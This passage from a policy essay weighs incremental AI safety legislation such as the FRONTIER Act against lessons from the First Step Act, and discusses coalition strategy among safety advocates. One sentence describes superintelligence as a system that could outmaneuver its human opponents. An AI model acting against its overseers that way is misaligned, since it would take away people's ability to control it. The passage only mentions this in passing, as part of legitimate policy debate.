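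Leicht has a similar reason for favoring federal audits, and he called the FRONTIER Act "worth going for". One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, described it as "only the first step". Hopwood would probably recognize this incremental strategy, since he feared that Congress might add provisions to a comprehensive bill, such as new mandatory minimums from Tom Cotton. Trahan and Obernolte made a similar choice when they took the frontier safety rules out of their much larger draft.

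ARI replies that a weak law can leave the most important decision with developers, who make it now. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would judge for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh the risks. ARI credits the bill with letting the government halt a deployment, but officials would intervene after a company with a strong reason to release the model had decided to do so.

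Bullock also takes seriously the risk that Congress would pass no further AI laws after the first. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so replacing their work with one federal deal could lock in the rules of 2026 indefinitely. Some safety advocates object to incremental deals because they think nothing short of strict limits on who may own powerful AI chips, or an international pause, would be enough to address the danger.

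Prison reformers had the same argument about the First Step Act. Roy Austin, a former Obama official, called it "a Pyrrhic victory" that left prisoners at the mercy of an indifferent government, according to the Washington Examiner's *First steps, second terms*. Lisel Petis of the R Street Institute defended it as agreement on several issues rather than an attempt to solve everything. The Brennan Center, which had warned Congress against the House version, has since called the law successful but acknowledged that efforts to extend it have stalled.

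The record of sentencing bills since the First Step Act should make supporters of an AI deal cautious about promising a second one. Higher murder rates and Senate politics also hindered those bills, so the record does not show that a first law prevents a second. Still, it is safer for allies to judge an AI bill as if Congress might not return to the subject for years. By that standard, a partial law looks much better if states can keep adding to it.

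### When allies mean different things by risk

Some safety advocates welcome people who worry about jobs, children or surveillance, because together they can win policies that none could win alone. The defeat of the ban on state AI laws is their best evidence. Others fear that a broad alliance will make their message less clear. If the public hears about "AI risk" mainly from people worried about chatbots, it may take "superintelligence" to mean a better chatbot rather than a system that could outmaneuver its human opponents.

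How much this matters depends on what the advocates want. Those who would be content with audits and incident reports can work with people who have never thought about loss of control, but those who want an international pause need allies who understand the case for it, because few people would accept such a drastic measure only to protect jobs.

Leicht thinks child safety groups and unions could come to see AI safety groups as a liability if they attracted hostile super PACs, and might stop inviting them to meetings. He would rather have many separate organizations make the case to different audiences, even if they sometimes fight each other. The prison reformers did something like this, since each side made its own case for reform.

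They could tolerate that ambiguity because the First Step Act specified its effects in days of credit and years of prison. If an AI bill required "safety" without defining it, each ally could imagine a different law, and they would discover their disagreement when regulators began to write the rules. Allies could reduce that risk by naming the harms each bill covers and writing separate bills for concerns such as child safety or jobs.
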